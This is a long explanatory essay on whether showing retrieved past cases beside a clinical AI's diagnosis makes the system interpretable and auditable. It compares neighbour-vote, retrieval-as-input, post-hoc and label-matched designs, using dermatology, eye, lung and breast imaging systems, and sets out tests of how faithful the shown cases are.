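# Whether retrieved reference cases make clinical AI interpretable and auditable

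## What retrieval-grounded clinical AI is and why it is called interpretable and auditable

Retrieval-grounded clinical AI supports medical decisions and shows relevant stored material beside its output. In most of these systems, the material is past patients' cases with known diagnoses. In systems built on language models, it is passages of text. Researchers and developers often call such software interpretable because a clinician can check the output against the material, and auditable because someone can trace the output afterwards.

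In dermatology, the left side of such a screen might show a doctor's photograph of a dark spot on a patient's back, taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying lens with its own light), with the predicted diagnosis "melanoma, 0.8". The right side might show five photographs of other patients' skin, four labeled melanoma and one labeled nevus, the medical word for an ordinary mole. A pathologist has confirmed each of these five diagnoses under a microscope. Each of the five is a reference case, a stored past case, usually with a known diagnosis, that a system shows beside its output.

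### How five photographs reach the screen

The system described in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features* (Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues, 2018) is very similar to this one and is a good example for explaining the parts.

The system first uses a model to turn an image or a record into an embedding, a list of numbers that lets a computer measure how close two images or records are. Tschandl and colleagues trained a neural network to classify skin images and read out the 2,048 numbers in its deepest feature layer, just before the layer that produces a diagnosis. Together these numbers represent the colours, edges and patterns in the photograph, though nobody has to know what any one of them stands for.

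Distance measures how far apart two embeddings are. The skin system instead uses cosine similarity, which rises as two embeddings get closer. For embeddings a and b it is (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and here it runs from 0 to 1. Across the team's three image collections, similarity to the new image averaged 0.667 for stored images with the same diagnosis and 0.601 for those with a different one. This difference is small, so many images with a different diagnosis will score high.

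Nearest-neighbour retrieval finds the stored cases whose embeddings are closest to the new case's. The program compares the new image with every stored image, ranks the stored images by similarity and keeps the top few. Tschandl and colleagues predicted a diagnosis by counting the labels of these neighbours, so four melanomas among five neighbours give melanoma a probability of 0.8. Researchers call the whole procedure content-based image retrieval (CBIR), which means searching an image collection by what the images show instead of by keywords.

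The reference set is the collection of stored cases that a system can retrieve from, and it matters as much as the network does. A network that had learned only three diagnoses scored 0.184 (where 1 is perfect) when labeling images from a collection with eight. When the same network searched stored cases from that collection and counted their labels, the score rose to 0.368. The network was not retrained, so the change in output came from the stored cases.

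The main alternative to reference cases is the heat map, or saliency map, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image mattered to the prediction. On the screen above, a heat map might put a red patch over one edge of the spot. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which the two most common ways of explaining AI in dermatology were CBIR and Grad-CAM, a heat-map method.

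Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) applies the same idea to text. A search program finds documents, such as treatment guidelines, and adds them to the input of a language model, which then writes its answer. The answer often includes citations, and the argument for them is much the same as for the five photographs, that the reader can look at the source.

### Why cases look like good explanations

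One argument for calling these systems interpretable is that doctors also reason from earlier cases. In *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) ran three experiments in which medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. They did better when they had earlier seen a similar case in the same setting, even when the two cases were two weeks apart. A similar case helped more than a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the benefit did not come merely from having the disease in mind. Norman and Brooks estimated that about 30% of dermatological diagnosis rests on similarity to a specific earlier example. *CogCBR*, a system that screens people's gait for neurodegenerative disease, draws the same parallel with physicians, who recall earlier patients, adapt what they concluded then, and check the result.

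This is good evidence that similar cases influence doctors' diagnoses. It is weaker evidence that cases retrieved by software do the same, because the doctors in those experiments relied on cases they remembered. Presumably, a similar case can also mislead a doctor if that patient had a different disease.

A second argument is that anyone who can read a skin photograph can read a reference case without knowing about machine learning. Tschandl and colleagues expected users to notice when the retrieved images "look nothing like the query image" and to conclude that the network could not help with that patient, which they could not tell from an output of "0.8" alone. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of explanation by example, add that stored cases are real data, so they are realistic by definition and no second model has to generate them.

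The same survey illustrates the problem with a new item and a retrieved item that are both red and both round. A person may assume that the colour matters when the model responded to the shape. The reader can see that the items look alike but can't tell which features the model matched. Some developers have responded by explaining the retrieval itself. *CheXtriev* *(2026)*, a system that finds similar chest radiographs, brings back the heat map to explain the retrieved cases. It hides one anatomical region of a retrieved image at a time, recomputes the cosine similarity, and colours the regions that lower it most when hidden.

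Retrieval-based systems are called auditable because each stored case can be identified. A log can list five case numbers, and a reviewer can use each one to find an image, a biopsy report and a date. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* made a similar argument in 2010. Its retrieval system, FIDE, was meant to document how a doctor interpreted an image, for repeatability, teaching and legal purposes. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for governing clinical AI, the record of each decision includes the source, identifier and strength of every piece of evidence, along with the input the system had at the time.

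Whether an auditor can trace a retrieved case to a patient's file depends on the system's design. *Aletheia* (2026), a diagnostic aid for clinics with few resources, stores cases that clinicians have reviewed but never collects patient identifiers. This protects patients if someone loses the device. However, an auditor who doubts the diagnosis in a stored case cannot check it against the patient's file, so the case can only serve as a textbook example would.

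### How the claim reached present systems

The claim long predates deep learning. It comes from case-based reasoning, an AI method that solves new problems by reusing old solutions. The standard cycle is to retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it does not fit, and retain the result for next time. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson call such systems "intrinsically interpretable" because they can explain a decision by presenting the cases its solution came from. Cunningham and Nugent (2009) described "inherent advantages in terms of transparency and user acceptability" in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*. They also reported that presenting only the nearest neighbour had shortcomings, which later papers mention less often than the advantages.

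In radiology, the idea grew out of teaching files, the collections of instructive cases with notes that radiologists have long kept. By the 2000s, several projects had added image search to these files. In *Towards case-based medical learning in radiological decision making using content-based image retrieval*, Welter, Deserno and colleagues (2011) proposed a system for training residents that combined case-based learning with image retrieval. They wrote that past cases and their similarity to the current one would justify a solution and so avoid a "black box" that might impede the physician's understanding. They intended the system for learning rather than routine diagnosis, and observed that case-based reasoning systems were rare in routine clinical use.

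Neural networks then changed what the claim was about. In a classical case-based system the retrieved case is where the answer comes from. A neural classifier produces its answer from its own weights and needs no stored case to do so. Researchers nevertheless attached case retrieval to such classifiers as an explanation, an arrangement that Poché and colleagues discuss under the name "twin systems". The 2018 skin study shows how easily one can miss the difference. With 16 neighbours, counting labels detected skin cancer about as well as the network's own output did: the areas under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, were 0.842, 0.806 and 0.852 on the three collections, against 0.830, 0.810 and 0.847. Equal accuracy over a whole collection does not mean that the two methods agree on a given patient, still less that they reach an answer in the same way. Tschandl and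 colleagues still wrote that similar images "reveal the knowledge base of a network decision". (MetaOptima, the company that funded the study, offered clinicians an educational image-search tool at the time.)

The wording in 2026 is at least as confident. *Mind the gap* (Spada, Erb-Eigner and colleagues, 2026), a review of image retrieval in radiology, states that linking predictions to similar past cases "improves transparency and interpretability". The example its table gives for this use is a technical study of liver scans, with findings on retrieval performance and the features the network extracts, though other rows report tests with readers. *CogCBR* states that "the retrieved cases themselves constitute the explanation". *Evidential Reasoning Advances Interpretable Real-World Disease Screening* (Lian, Zhou and Qin, 2026) coins the term "retrospection interpretability" for its system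 EviScreen, which feeds retrieved image regions into its prediction. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) applies the word "auditing" to displays that combine a patient's predicted risk of death with cards of retrieved evidence.

User testing has lagged behind this work. Gates and colleagues quote an earlier survey on the field's "embarrassment of user testing", which found that only a handful of the works it covered had tested their explanations on people. In the best-known early experiment, which used predictions of whether drinkers leaving a pub were over the legal limit for driving, people found a prediction more convincing when it came with a past case than when it came with a rule. But a convincing explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer as much as a right one.

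Clinical use is also limited. Spada and colleagues write that no commercial image-retrieval system exists for clinical radiology and that the few prototypes are in academic settings, partly because there is a lack of curated collections with verified diagnoses. They consider verification essential because even a very similar case can mislead if its diagnosis is unverified.

### Three claims that travel together

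"You can check it because you can see the cases" contains three separate claims, and evidence for any one of them leaves the others open:

- The clinician can tell from the cases whether the output is right.
- The cases show what the model computed.
- An auditor can reconstruct the output later.

The clinician's check depends on how people behave, and its most serious failure is over-reliance, which means following the AI's answer when it is wrong. *Healthy skepticism in AI* *(2026)* reports from its research team's own work that clinicians unconditionally trusted predictions from a computer model of patients, even when the team knew some of them were false. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* *(2026)* reviews evidence that adding explanations can increase over-reliance and make errors harder to detect.

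Faithfulness is how far an explanation, such as a set of retrieved cases, reflects what the model actually computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* *(2020)* gives the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations to write reasons for another model's decisions. Its reasons will sound right, but they are not guaranteed to match how the model reached those decisions. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* *(2026)* points out that a heat map can cover a breast lesion because of the image's structure or the way software prepared it, even if the model did not use the lesion. Reference cases are, if anything, easier to mistake for faithful explanations, because real photographs and biopsies look like evidence even when they had no part in the prediction.

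A clinical AI system is auditable if someone can later reconstruct and examine how it produced a given output. This depends on what the software stored and whether the model and reference set still exist as they were at the time.

The dermatology screen can satisfy any one of the three claims without satisfying the other two. Suppose that a classifier wrongly outputs "melanoma", and that a separate search program, running on a different network, finds five harmless age spots that look exactly like the patient's. The dermatologist compares them and correctly doubts the prediction. The cases helped the dermatologist question the prediction, but they don't show why the classifier erred, and if the clinic saved no record of the episode, nobody can reconstruct it.

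Now suppose the prediction comes from counting the labels of the five neighbours. The cases are faithful to the prediction because they produced the 0.8. But the network may have placed the images close together because one clinic's camera gives them the same faint colour cast, and that clinic mostly photographs melanomas. The dermatologist sees five dark spots and sees no reason to doubt the prediction. If the hospital also adds new cases every night and keeps no old versions of the collection, the same photograph may bring up different neighbours next month.

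In a last version, the software logs the photograph, the model version, the state of the reference set and the five case numbers, so an auditor can rerun it and get the identical screen. But the designers restricted the search to images with the label the classifier had already chosen, as Xu and colleagues did with the three similar images in their experiment. If the classifier wrongly chooses "melanoma", the retrieved cases will all be melanomas, and the dermatologist learns nothing from their agreement. The auditor can't learn from them how the classifier arrived at melanoma either, because the search started from that answer. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* *(2026)* separates auditability from clinical correctness and usefulness for its own system, which derives explanations from explicit rules and publishes the material needed to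 replay them. The paper reports 99.29% on one internal consistency measure and takes its evaluation as proof of "structural auditability", but leaves clinical correctness and usefulness to separate studies.

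## Finding out how the retrieved cases enter the prediction

At least four different programs could put the same dermatology screen in front of a doctor, with the same predicted diagnosis and the same five labeled photographs:

- Neighbour vote: the program counts the labels of the retrieved cases, and the count is the prediction.
- Retrieval as input: a further neural network takes in the retrieved cases along with the new image and computes the prediction from both.
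- Post-hoc lookup: a separate model makes the prediction from the new image alone, and a search program finds similar cases afterwards.
- Label-matched lookup: the same as a post-hoc lookup, except that the search covers only cases with the diagnosis the model has just predicted.

The doctor can't tell these programs apart by looking. They differ in what would have happened to the prediction if one of the five cases had been missing from the reference set.

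### Counting the neighbours' labels

The neighbour vote is the only one of the four that a reader can check by hand. Suppose the search returns five stored photographs, A to E, at the distances in the table below. A smaller distance means a closer match. Three of the five are melanomas, so the plain vote for melanoma is 3/5, or 0.60.

A program can also give closer cases more weight, for example by setting each case's weight to 1 divided by its distance. The three melanomas then have weights of 5, 3.33 and 2, which add up to 10.33. The weights of all five cases add up to 14.5, so the weighted vote for melanoma is 10.33/14.5, or 0.71.

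| Stored case | Distance | Label | Weight | Plain vote without this case | Weighted vote without this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | melanoma | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.3 | melanoma | 3.33 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.4 | nevus | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| D | 0.5 | melanoma | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| E | 0.6 | nevus | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

Removing case A lowers the weighted vote from 0.71 to 0.56, while removing case C raises it to 0.86. A doctor trying to understand the 0.71 would probably look first at case A, the closest melanoma, and could easily overlook that case C, a nevus, lowers the score by the same amount.

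A working system would normally replace the removed case with the next closest one. If that were a nevus at a distance of 0.7, the weighted vote without A would be 0.49, below one half, instead of 0.56. Anyone reporting such a removal test should therefore state whether the sixth case replaced the removed one.

Even with a plain vote, the diagnosis need not match the majority of the retrieved cases. *A feasibility study for a persistent homology based k-Nearest Neighbor search algorithm* (2016) used a collection of 107 skin lesions, 35 of them melanomas, and called a new lesion a nevus only if melanomas were rarer among its neighbours than in the whole collection. With five neighbours, the cutoff is 5 × 35/107, or 1.64, so two melanomas are enough for a diagnosis of melanoma. The program would therefore be working as intended if it showed a doctor three nevi, two melanomas and the output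 "melanoma". The study's distance-weighted version amounts to the same rule, but compares the weighted vote with 35/107, or 0.33.

The choice of cutoff has a large effect on the predictions. Tschandl and colleagues retrieved 16 images for each new one in the largest of their three collections. When they called a lesion malignant if at least a quarter of the 16 were malignant, they caught 87.4% of the cancers and correctly cleared 63.9% of the harmless lesions. With a cutoff of one half, applied to the same retrieved images, the figures were 74.2% and 81.2%.

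The number of cases used in the prediction also matters, because the screen may show only some of them. In that collection, which had eight diagnoses, predictions from retrieved images came close to the network's own accuracy in naming the exact diagnosis only when they used more than 20 images. With only two images, the area under the curve for detecting skin cancer was 0.791, against 0.847 for the network. A designer therefore has a good reason to use more cases than a doctor would want to look at, in which case the five on display are only some of those that determined the prediction.

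MetaOptima's own image-search tool is close to a neighbour vote. MetaOptima's *Visual Search Feature* describes how it computes the most common diagnoses and the risk of malignancy from the 20 most similar images in the company's database, and warns that these statistics may change as the database grows. According to DermEngine's *How Do I Use Visual Search?*, the help page for the same product, a user who thinks that a listed image doesn't look similar can remove it, and the statistics update. (The help page also states that the product is not a diagnostic tool.)

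This lets the user run the removal test from the table on a real patient, which most systems don't offer. But the user can also steer the result. A doctor who already suspects melanoma could judge C and E to be poor matches, remove both, and get a vote of 1.00.

### Looking up the cases afterwards

Now suppose the same screen comes from a post-hoc lookup. The classifier computes a melanoma score of 0.71 from the patient's photograph, and a search program then finds A to E. The score stays at 0.71 if someone deletes A from the reference set, deletes all five cases, or replaces them all with photographs of healthy skin.

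The five cases may still have influenced the score, because the classifier may have been trained on them. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiments, the training images were also the images available for retrieval. Retraining the classifier without case A might change the score a little, but removing A from the search does not test this, and the screen does not show the doctor how large the change would be.

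Searching with the classifier's own embedding is better than using an unrelated network, but the search still doesn't compare cases the way the classifier does. The classifier's final layer multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, and some of these weights are much larger than others, while cosine similarity doesn't use these weights. Developers sometimes cite the shared embedding to reassure readers that the retrieved cases are close "in the eyes of the model", but this overlooks the difference in weighting.

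A search can rank a stored image as very similar to the patient's image even when the classifier gives the two opposite diagnoses. Suppose a made-up network has only two numbers in its embedding, with (5.0, 1.0) for the patient's image and (5.0, 0.6) for a stored image. Their cosine similarity is 0.997, so the stored image would rank very high in a search. The final layer ignores the first number, multiplies the second by 10, subtracts 8, and converts the result z into a probability using 1/(1 + e^−z). The patient's image gets z = 2 and a melanoma probability of 0.88, while the stored image gets z = −2 and a probability of 0.12.

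Such extreme cases are probably uncommon, because real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and training tends to place images with the same diagnosis near each other. Still, two images can be close in the embedding and get different predictions from the classifier.

### Feeding the cases into another network

When retrieved cases are fed into another network, they affect the score, but a reader can't tell how by looking at them. Lian and colleagues' EviScreen, which screens eye photographs, chest X-rays and skin images for disease, is a good example because their paper describes each step.

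EviScreen stores small square patches of images instead of whole cases. It keeps one bank of patches from healthy patients and another from diseased patients. For skin, the banks hold patches from benign and malignant lesions, because doctors rarely photograph normal skin. A pretrained model turns each patch into 1,024 numbers. The program then discards some patches from each bank, choosing them so that none is far from a patch it keeps. For eye photographs, the two banks together hold about 256,000 patches.

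Given a new image, the program computes the same kind of embedding for each of its patches and finds the k nearest stored patches in each bank. The next step is cross-attention, a way for a network to mix information from one set of items into another. For a patch z of the new image and its retrieved patches e₁ to eₖ from one bank, each retrieved patch gets the weight

wᵢ = exp(z · eᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(z · eⱼ/√d)

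where d is the number of entries in the embedding. The weights add up to 1, and the network replaces z with the weighted average of the retrieved patches. (It first passes the retrieved patches through a learned transformation, which the formula leaves out.) The patches of the image then exchange information with each other, and the network repeats both steps over four layers. Finally, a small network takes one summary from the healthy branch and one from the diseased branch and outputs the score.

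For every patch, the procedure retrieves k healthy neighbours and k diseased ones, whatever the image shows. The label counts are therefore always equal, and the procedure does not use them. A doctor who sees three healthy patches next to three diseased ones, as in the paper's figures, can compare how well they match but cannot work out the score from that comparison.

The network would also take in more retrieved patches than a reader could realistically check. An eye photograph has 256 patches, and retrieving three neighbours for each from both banks gives 1,536. The figures show only the six retrieved for one selected patch.

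The labels are rough too. A diseased patient's image contains plenty of healthy tissue, and nobody marked which patches contain the disease, so some patches in the diseased bank are normal. Lian and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding 20% healthy samples to the diseased bank. On JSIEC, one of their two test collections of eye photographs, AUROC (the area under the curve, here out of 100) fell only from 98.06 to 97.71. Because the added healthy samples barely hurt performance, a reader can't take good performance as evidence that a patch the display frames as diseased shows diseased tissue.

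Lian and colleagues tested how much EviScreen relies on its retrieved patches by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and measures the loss in performance. Removing retrieval lowered AUROC only slightly on JSIEC, from 98.06 to 97.78, but by about five points on RIADD, the other eye collection, from 91.32 to 86.12. At a threshold that catches 95% of diseased eyes, the share of healthy eyes correctly cleared fell from 94.74% to 92.73% on JSIEC and from 72.92% to 61.86% on RIADD.

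The paper does not report what the network received in place of the missing patches, or whether the team retrained it without them. If the team did retrain it, the results show how well a network can perform without retrieval, not how much the finished system relies on it.

More importantly, the ablation measures average dependence on the patches, which doesn't show whether they mattered for a particular patient. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen diseased image scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two diseased patients score 0.9 and 0.4 with retrieval, and 0.4 and 0.9 without it. Both scores changed a lot, but the list of scores for diseased patients is the same, so AUROC doesn't change. The small difference on JSIEC could therefore occur even if retrieval had large effects on individual patients, and retrieval may have made no difference for many patients in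 RIADD despite the five-point difference there.

The averages seem to obscure large differences between diseases. Lian and colleagues also compared EviScreen with an ordinary fine-tuned model that stores no patches. For each disease in JSIEC, they set the threshold low enough to miss no patient with that disease and measured the share of healthy eyes each model still cleared. EviScreen cleared 100% for peripheral retinal degeneration, compared with 10.53% for the ordinary model, but 92.11% for yellow-white spots on the retina, where the ordinary model cleared 100%. The two models differ in more than retrieval, so the comparison only roughly indicates where the patches help.

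EviScreen also has a simpler version that uses the same two banks without the later networks. For each patch of the new image, it takes the average distance to the nearest healthy patches and subtracts the average distance to the nearest diseased ones. A positive result means the patch looks more like the diseased bank. The program sets negative results to zero and pools the rest into a score. This is much closer to a neighbour vote, since anyone with the distances can recompute the score and see which stored patches raised it.

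The simpler version had an AUROC of 96.76 on JSIEC, 90.42 on RIADD and 97.21 on skin images, at most 1.3 points below the full system. On chest X-rays the gap was larger, 92.30 against 96.72. At the threshold that catches 95% of diseased patients, the simpler version cleared 66.60% of healthy patients and the full system cleared 84.04%. So for eye and skin images, a hospital could have a score that people can trace with a fairly small loss in AUROC. For chest X-rays, the traceable score would produce many more false alarms. Both versions could show a doctor the same patches.

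Lian and colleagues present the retrieved patches as a form of interpretability, but they did not test them on clinicians. The main text has no clinician evaluation, and the appendix has only an experiment labeled a reader study. That term usually means an experiment in which clinicians assess the same kind of cases with and without a tool. Here, experts outlined lesions on 20 eye photographs, and the team measured how well EviScreen's abnormality maps overlapped with the outlines. EviScreen's overlap score was 0.66, where 1 is perfect, against 0.58 and 0.45 for two other methods. The study did not test whether an eye doctor would find the retrieved patches relevant or make better decisions after seeing them.

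Other systems mix the cases in even more thoroughly. *MKG-CARE* (2026) links the retrieved images to symptoms and diseases in a network. Information passes along these links, so the data for each retrieved image comes to include medical concepts, and the data for each symptom comes to include statistics from several similar images. The system then combines the result with the features of the patient's own image and passes it to a classifier. Removing one retrieved image would change the numbers for the symptoms linked to it and, through them, the numbers for the other retrieved images. The doctor could look at a retrieved image, but the classifier never receives that case on its own.

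Language models that answer from retrieved documents also belong to this group. Prototype networks form a separate group because they compare an image with a fixed set of learned examples rather than searching a collection.

### Choosing cases that carry the predicted label

Xu and colleagues' restricted search was a label-matched lookup. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) also used one, showing clinicians four confirmed images of the condition the AI had predicted from a chest X-ray.

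When a label-matched lookup retrieves only cases that share the predicted label, their agreement doesn't help a doctor judge whether the prediction is right. Suppose a classifier calls 100 lesions melanoma and is right about 80 of them. The doctor sees five melanoma labels all 100 times, so the chance that a prediction is right is still 80% after seeing them.

A search of the whole reference set, by contrast, can return cases whose labels disagree with the prediction, so the labels carry information about whether it is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all five neighbours are melanomas for 60 of the 80 correct predictions but for only 5 of the 20 wrong ones. Full agreement then raises the chance that the prediction is right to 60/65, or 92%, and anything less lowers it to 20/35, or 57%.

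The two screens can look identical, so a doctor who doesn't know about the filter would have good reason to treat the five matching labels as five more pieces of evidence for melanoma.

Defenders of this design can reply that the doctor is supposed to look at the pictures and, I think, that the labels are irrelevant.

If the classifier is wrong and the lesion is really a harmless age spot, even the closest melanomas in the collection may look different from it. Tschandl and colleagues expected users to notice this difference, which can serve as a warning even when the labels can't disagree.

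Suppose, in the same invented example, that the retrieved melanomas look clearly unlike the patient's lesion in 10 of the 20 wrong predictions and in 4 of the 80 correct ones. When the doctor sees a clear mismatch, the chance that the prediction is right drops from 80% to 4/14, or 29%. All of this information comes from the doctor's own comparison. Solomon and colleagues designed their display around that comparison and count it as the second of the two factors in the name.

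The reply is good, but it depends on how the program picks the images. A program that returns the closest melanomas picks the ones most likely to pass as a match. Some melanomas look like age spots, and a larger reference set is more likely to contain one, so the warning would get weaker as the collection grows. Showing typical melanomas avoids this problem but creates another. An unusual-looking melanoma will also differ from the typical ones, so the doctor may reject a correct prediction.

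### Working out the design from a paper or product file

The most reliable method is to find the step that produces the score on the screen and list what goes into it. If the neighbours' labels go in, the score is a neighbour vote. If their embeddings go into a network with trained weights, retrieval is an input. If only the new image goes in, the cases come from a separate lookup, and the last step is to check whether it searches the whole reference set or only cases with the predicted diagnosis. General descriptions are much less reliable, since phrases such as "based on similar cases" fit all four designs.

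QuantX, a program that helps radiologists assess breast lesions on MRI scans, is a useful exercise. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed it in 2017, and Innolitics hosts a copy of the agency's decision summary. The program measures features of a lesion, such as its shape and how quickly it takes up contrast agent, and a trained algorithm combines them into a single number, the QI score. The radiologist also sees the 45 most similar lesions from a database with known outcomes. (The radiology review by Spada and colleagues found no commercial image-retrieval system in clinical radiology. QuantX comes close, though it searches by one number at a time instead of by the image as a whole.)

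According to the summary, the QI score "is used to find similar cases". The system therefore computes the score before it retrieves the cases, so the retrieval is a post-hoc lookup. Deleting a lesion from the database would change the displayed cases but not the score.

The program retrieves the 45 lesions whose values are closest to the patient's on whichever feature the radiologist selects. If that feature is the QI score, a lesion that scores 42 brings up others that score about 42. These lesions may not look alike, because one can get its score for an irregular outline and another for its uptake of contrast agent. The algorithm learned to separate malignant from benign lesions, so a high score will mostly bring up malignant ones. Searching by score therefore partly filters the cases by diagnosis, even though the search has no explicit filter for it.

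The labels of the 45 cases are still informative because they show roughly how often known lesions with that score were malignant. But the database is also the training set. The area under the curve for the QI score was 0.86 on the database and 0.75 on 111 separate cases, or 0.71 when the program started from the points that radiologists had marked in the reader study. The FDA noted that the separate cases included some chosen to be difficult, so training explains only part of the gap. Even so, the 45 labels probably make the score look more reliable than it would be for a new patient.

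QuantX also sets no minimum similarity, so it brings up 45 cases even for a very unusual lesion. The radiologist at least has a chance to notice that they don't match.

The second file is for RevealAI-Lung, which assesses nodules on lung scans and was cleared by the agency in January 2026. The software is most likely an ordinary trained classifier, even though it returns a "similarity score". According to the summary published by the FDA (2026), it "compares the nodule characteristics with a clinically established database of lung nodules", which could describe a neighbour vote. But the section on the algorithm explains that the software extracts thousands of features from the scan, and that the developers used machine learning to relate such features to confirmed diagnoses in the database. The comparison therefore most likely took place during training.

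The same summary compares RevealAI-Lung with an earlier product, Optellum, whose "Lung Cancer Prediction" score comes from a neural network that ends in a malignant-or-benign classification layer. Both products show the score next to a histogram of the scores of known benign and malignant nodules. A radiologist using RevealAI-Lung can see how many training nodules of each kind received a given score, but the display doesn't show individual nodules to compare with the patient's.

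## Testing whether the retrieved cases reflect what the model computed

Anyone who can run a system can check how it uses retrieved cases without relying on a paper or product file. They can keep the patient's image the same, change the cases, and see whether the prediction changes. It makes sense to remove the cases first, then replace them with random ones, and then change their labels, because each test resolves a question left open by the previous one.

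The table shows what to expect for the invented patient, whose melanoma score of 0.71 came from cases A to E in the neighbour vote.

| Change | Neighbour vote | Retrieval as input | Post-hoc lookup | Label-matched lookup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove all five cases | No score | Unknown until tested | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Swap them for random cases | On average, near the share of melanomas in the reference set | Unknown until tested | 0.71 | 0.71 |
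| Swap "melanoma" and "nevus" on all five | 0.29 | Unknown until tested | 0.71 | 0.71, but the relabeled cases drop off the screen |

Three of the four designs determine the test results in advance, so testing them mainly catches errors in the documentation. For example, if deleting the cases changes the score, the cases don't come from a post-hoc lookup, even if the developer says they do. The tests are most useful for systems that feed the cases into another network.

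### Changing the cases

The easiest test is to remove the retrieved cases, but the result is easy to misread. *DoubleTake* (2026) describes a system that distinguishes easily confused medical images by comparing each with three retrieved references. The full system answered 64.20% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 3.69%. Without retrieval, it declined to answer all of them. The paper concludes that outside visual evidence is essential on this benchmark. But a program built to compare an image with references may decline because it has none, even if their content would hardly have affected its answer.

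In the same experiment, replacing the three chosen references with the plain closest matches lowered accuracy to 51.42% but left the share of unanswered questions at about 3%. So the answers depended on which references the system received, not only on whether it received any.

Removing one case at a time can also miss real dependence. If a model receives two nearly identical melanomas, deleting either one may leave the score unchanged, because the other supplies the same information. Testers should therefore remove cases in groups as well. *Explaining graph convolutional network predictions for clinicians* does this for an Alzheimer's classifier that links patients in a graph, removing the neighbouring patients of one class and estimating how much the prediction changes.

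Swapping in random cases avoids the problem with *DoubleTake*'s removal test because the network still receives the usual number of cases, so any change in the score must come from their content. The random cases should come from the same collection, since a network trained on skin photographs may react strangely to a chest X-ray. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* found a similar problem in tests of heat maps on breast MRI, where the ranking of the explanation methods could depend on how the researchers altered the images.

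*LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models* (Mazor and Hope, 2025) reports something close to a swap test. Its system, CLARE, gives a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) the patient's image and one retrieved case, then repeats this for each retrieved case. For many patients, different retrieved images led to different answers. In one example, a model called a benign breast ultrasound cancerous when it was also given a cancerous one.

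Their results give a rough estimate of how often this happens. On a skin lesion dataset, one version of CLARE was right 76% of the time. When the researchers used hindsight to pick the retrieved case that led to the right answer, accuracy rose to 85%. So for at least about 9% of the lesions, the answer depended on which retrieved case the model received. On breast ultrasound, accuracy was 87% either way.

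CLARE's final probability is an average of these separate answers, weighted by how closely each case matched. Suppose three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model's melanoma probabilities using each case are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted average is 0.63, or 0.36 without the first case. A reader with these numbers could run the removal test by hand, as with a neighbour vote. This isn't possible with EviScreen, because it mixes its retrieved patches together before scoring.

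Changing the labels of the retrieved cases tests whether a network uses their diagnoses or only their appearance. *REMEMBER* (Can, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for diagnosing dementia from brain scans on which this test would be easy to run. Each retrieved case enters the network as a scan and text giving the abnormality, the diagnosis and the radiologist's description. A tester could keep the scans and replace the text for Alzheimer's disease with text for a healthy brain. The description would have to change too, because it can reveal the diagnosis.

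Experiments with labeled text examples suggest that the effect of changing the labels is hard to predict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped labels such as "positive" and "negative" on the examples in a language model's input, and concluded that small models can't learn the swapped meanings. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the models, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. In a related test, those two models gained little from correct labels but did much worse when every label was wrong. Testers should therefore try labels that are all wrong as well as random ones.

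The three results are most useful together. If removing the cases changes the score but replacing them with random ones doesn't, the network needs some input there but makes little use of its content. If random cases change the score but new labels don't, the network probably uses how the cases look. Some models give different answers to identical inputs, so a tester should first run the unchanged system several times to see how much the score varies on its own.

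These tests can also check the numbers some systems display beside each case. REMEMBER's report lists an attention weight for each retrieved case as that case's contribution. The weights add up to 1, and the network uses them to average the cases into a summary. A final network combines this summary with the patient's scan. If the summary doesn't affect the final network's output, a case with a weight of 0.7 contributes nothing. The weights are also never negative, so a healthy brain could have the highest weight while lowering the score for dementia. Deleting the case and recomputing the score would reveal either problem.

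### Changing the model

A post-hoc lookup can still reflect something about the model if it searches with the model's own embedding. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing how a trained network and a network with random weights ranked the stored cases by similarity. If the two rankings match, the search can't reflect anything the model learned.

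Searches that compared raw inputs were bound to fail because they don't use the network. Searches passed when they used the last layer before the output, with either ordinary distance or cosine similarity. Searches that combined all the layers failed because the two rankings stayed similar on some datasets.

Hanawa and colleagues call this a minimal requirement. A search can meet it and still return cases with the opposite prediction.

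### Measuring consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that a tester can estimate from a system's outputs alone. Consistency is how often inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. If f(x) is the prediction for image x and e(x) is its explanation, the consistency at x is

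mᶜ(x) = Pr(f(x′) = f(x) | e(x′) = e(x))

where x′ is another image drawn from the patients the system will meet. The average over all patients is the consistency of the whole system.

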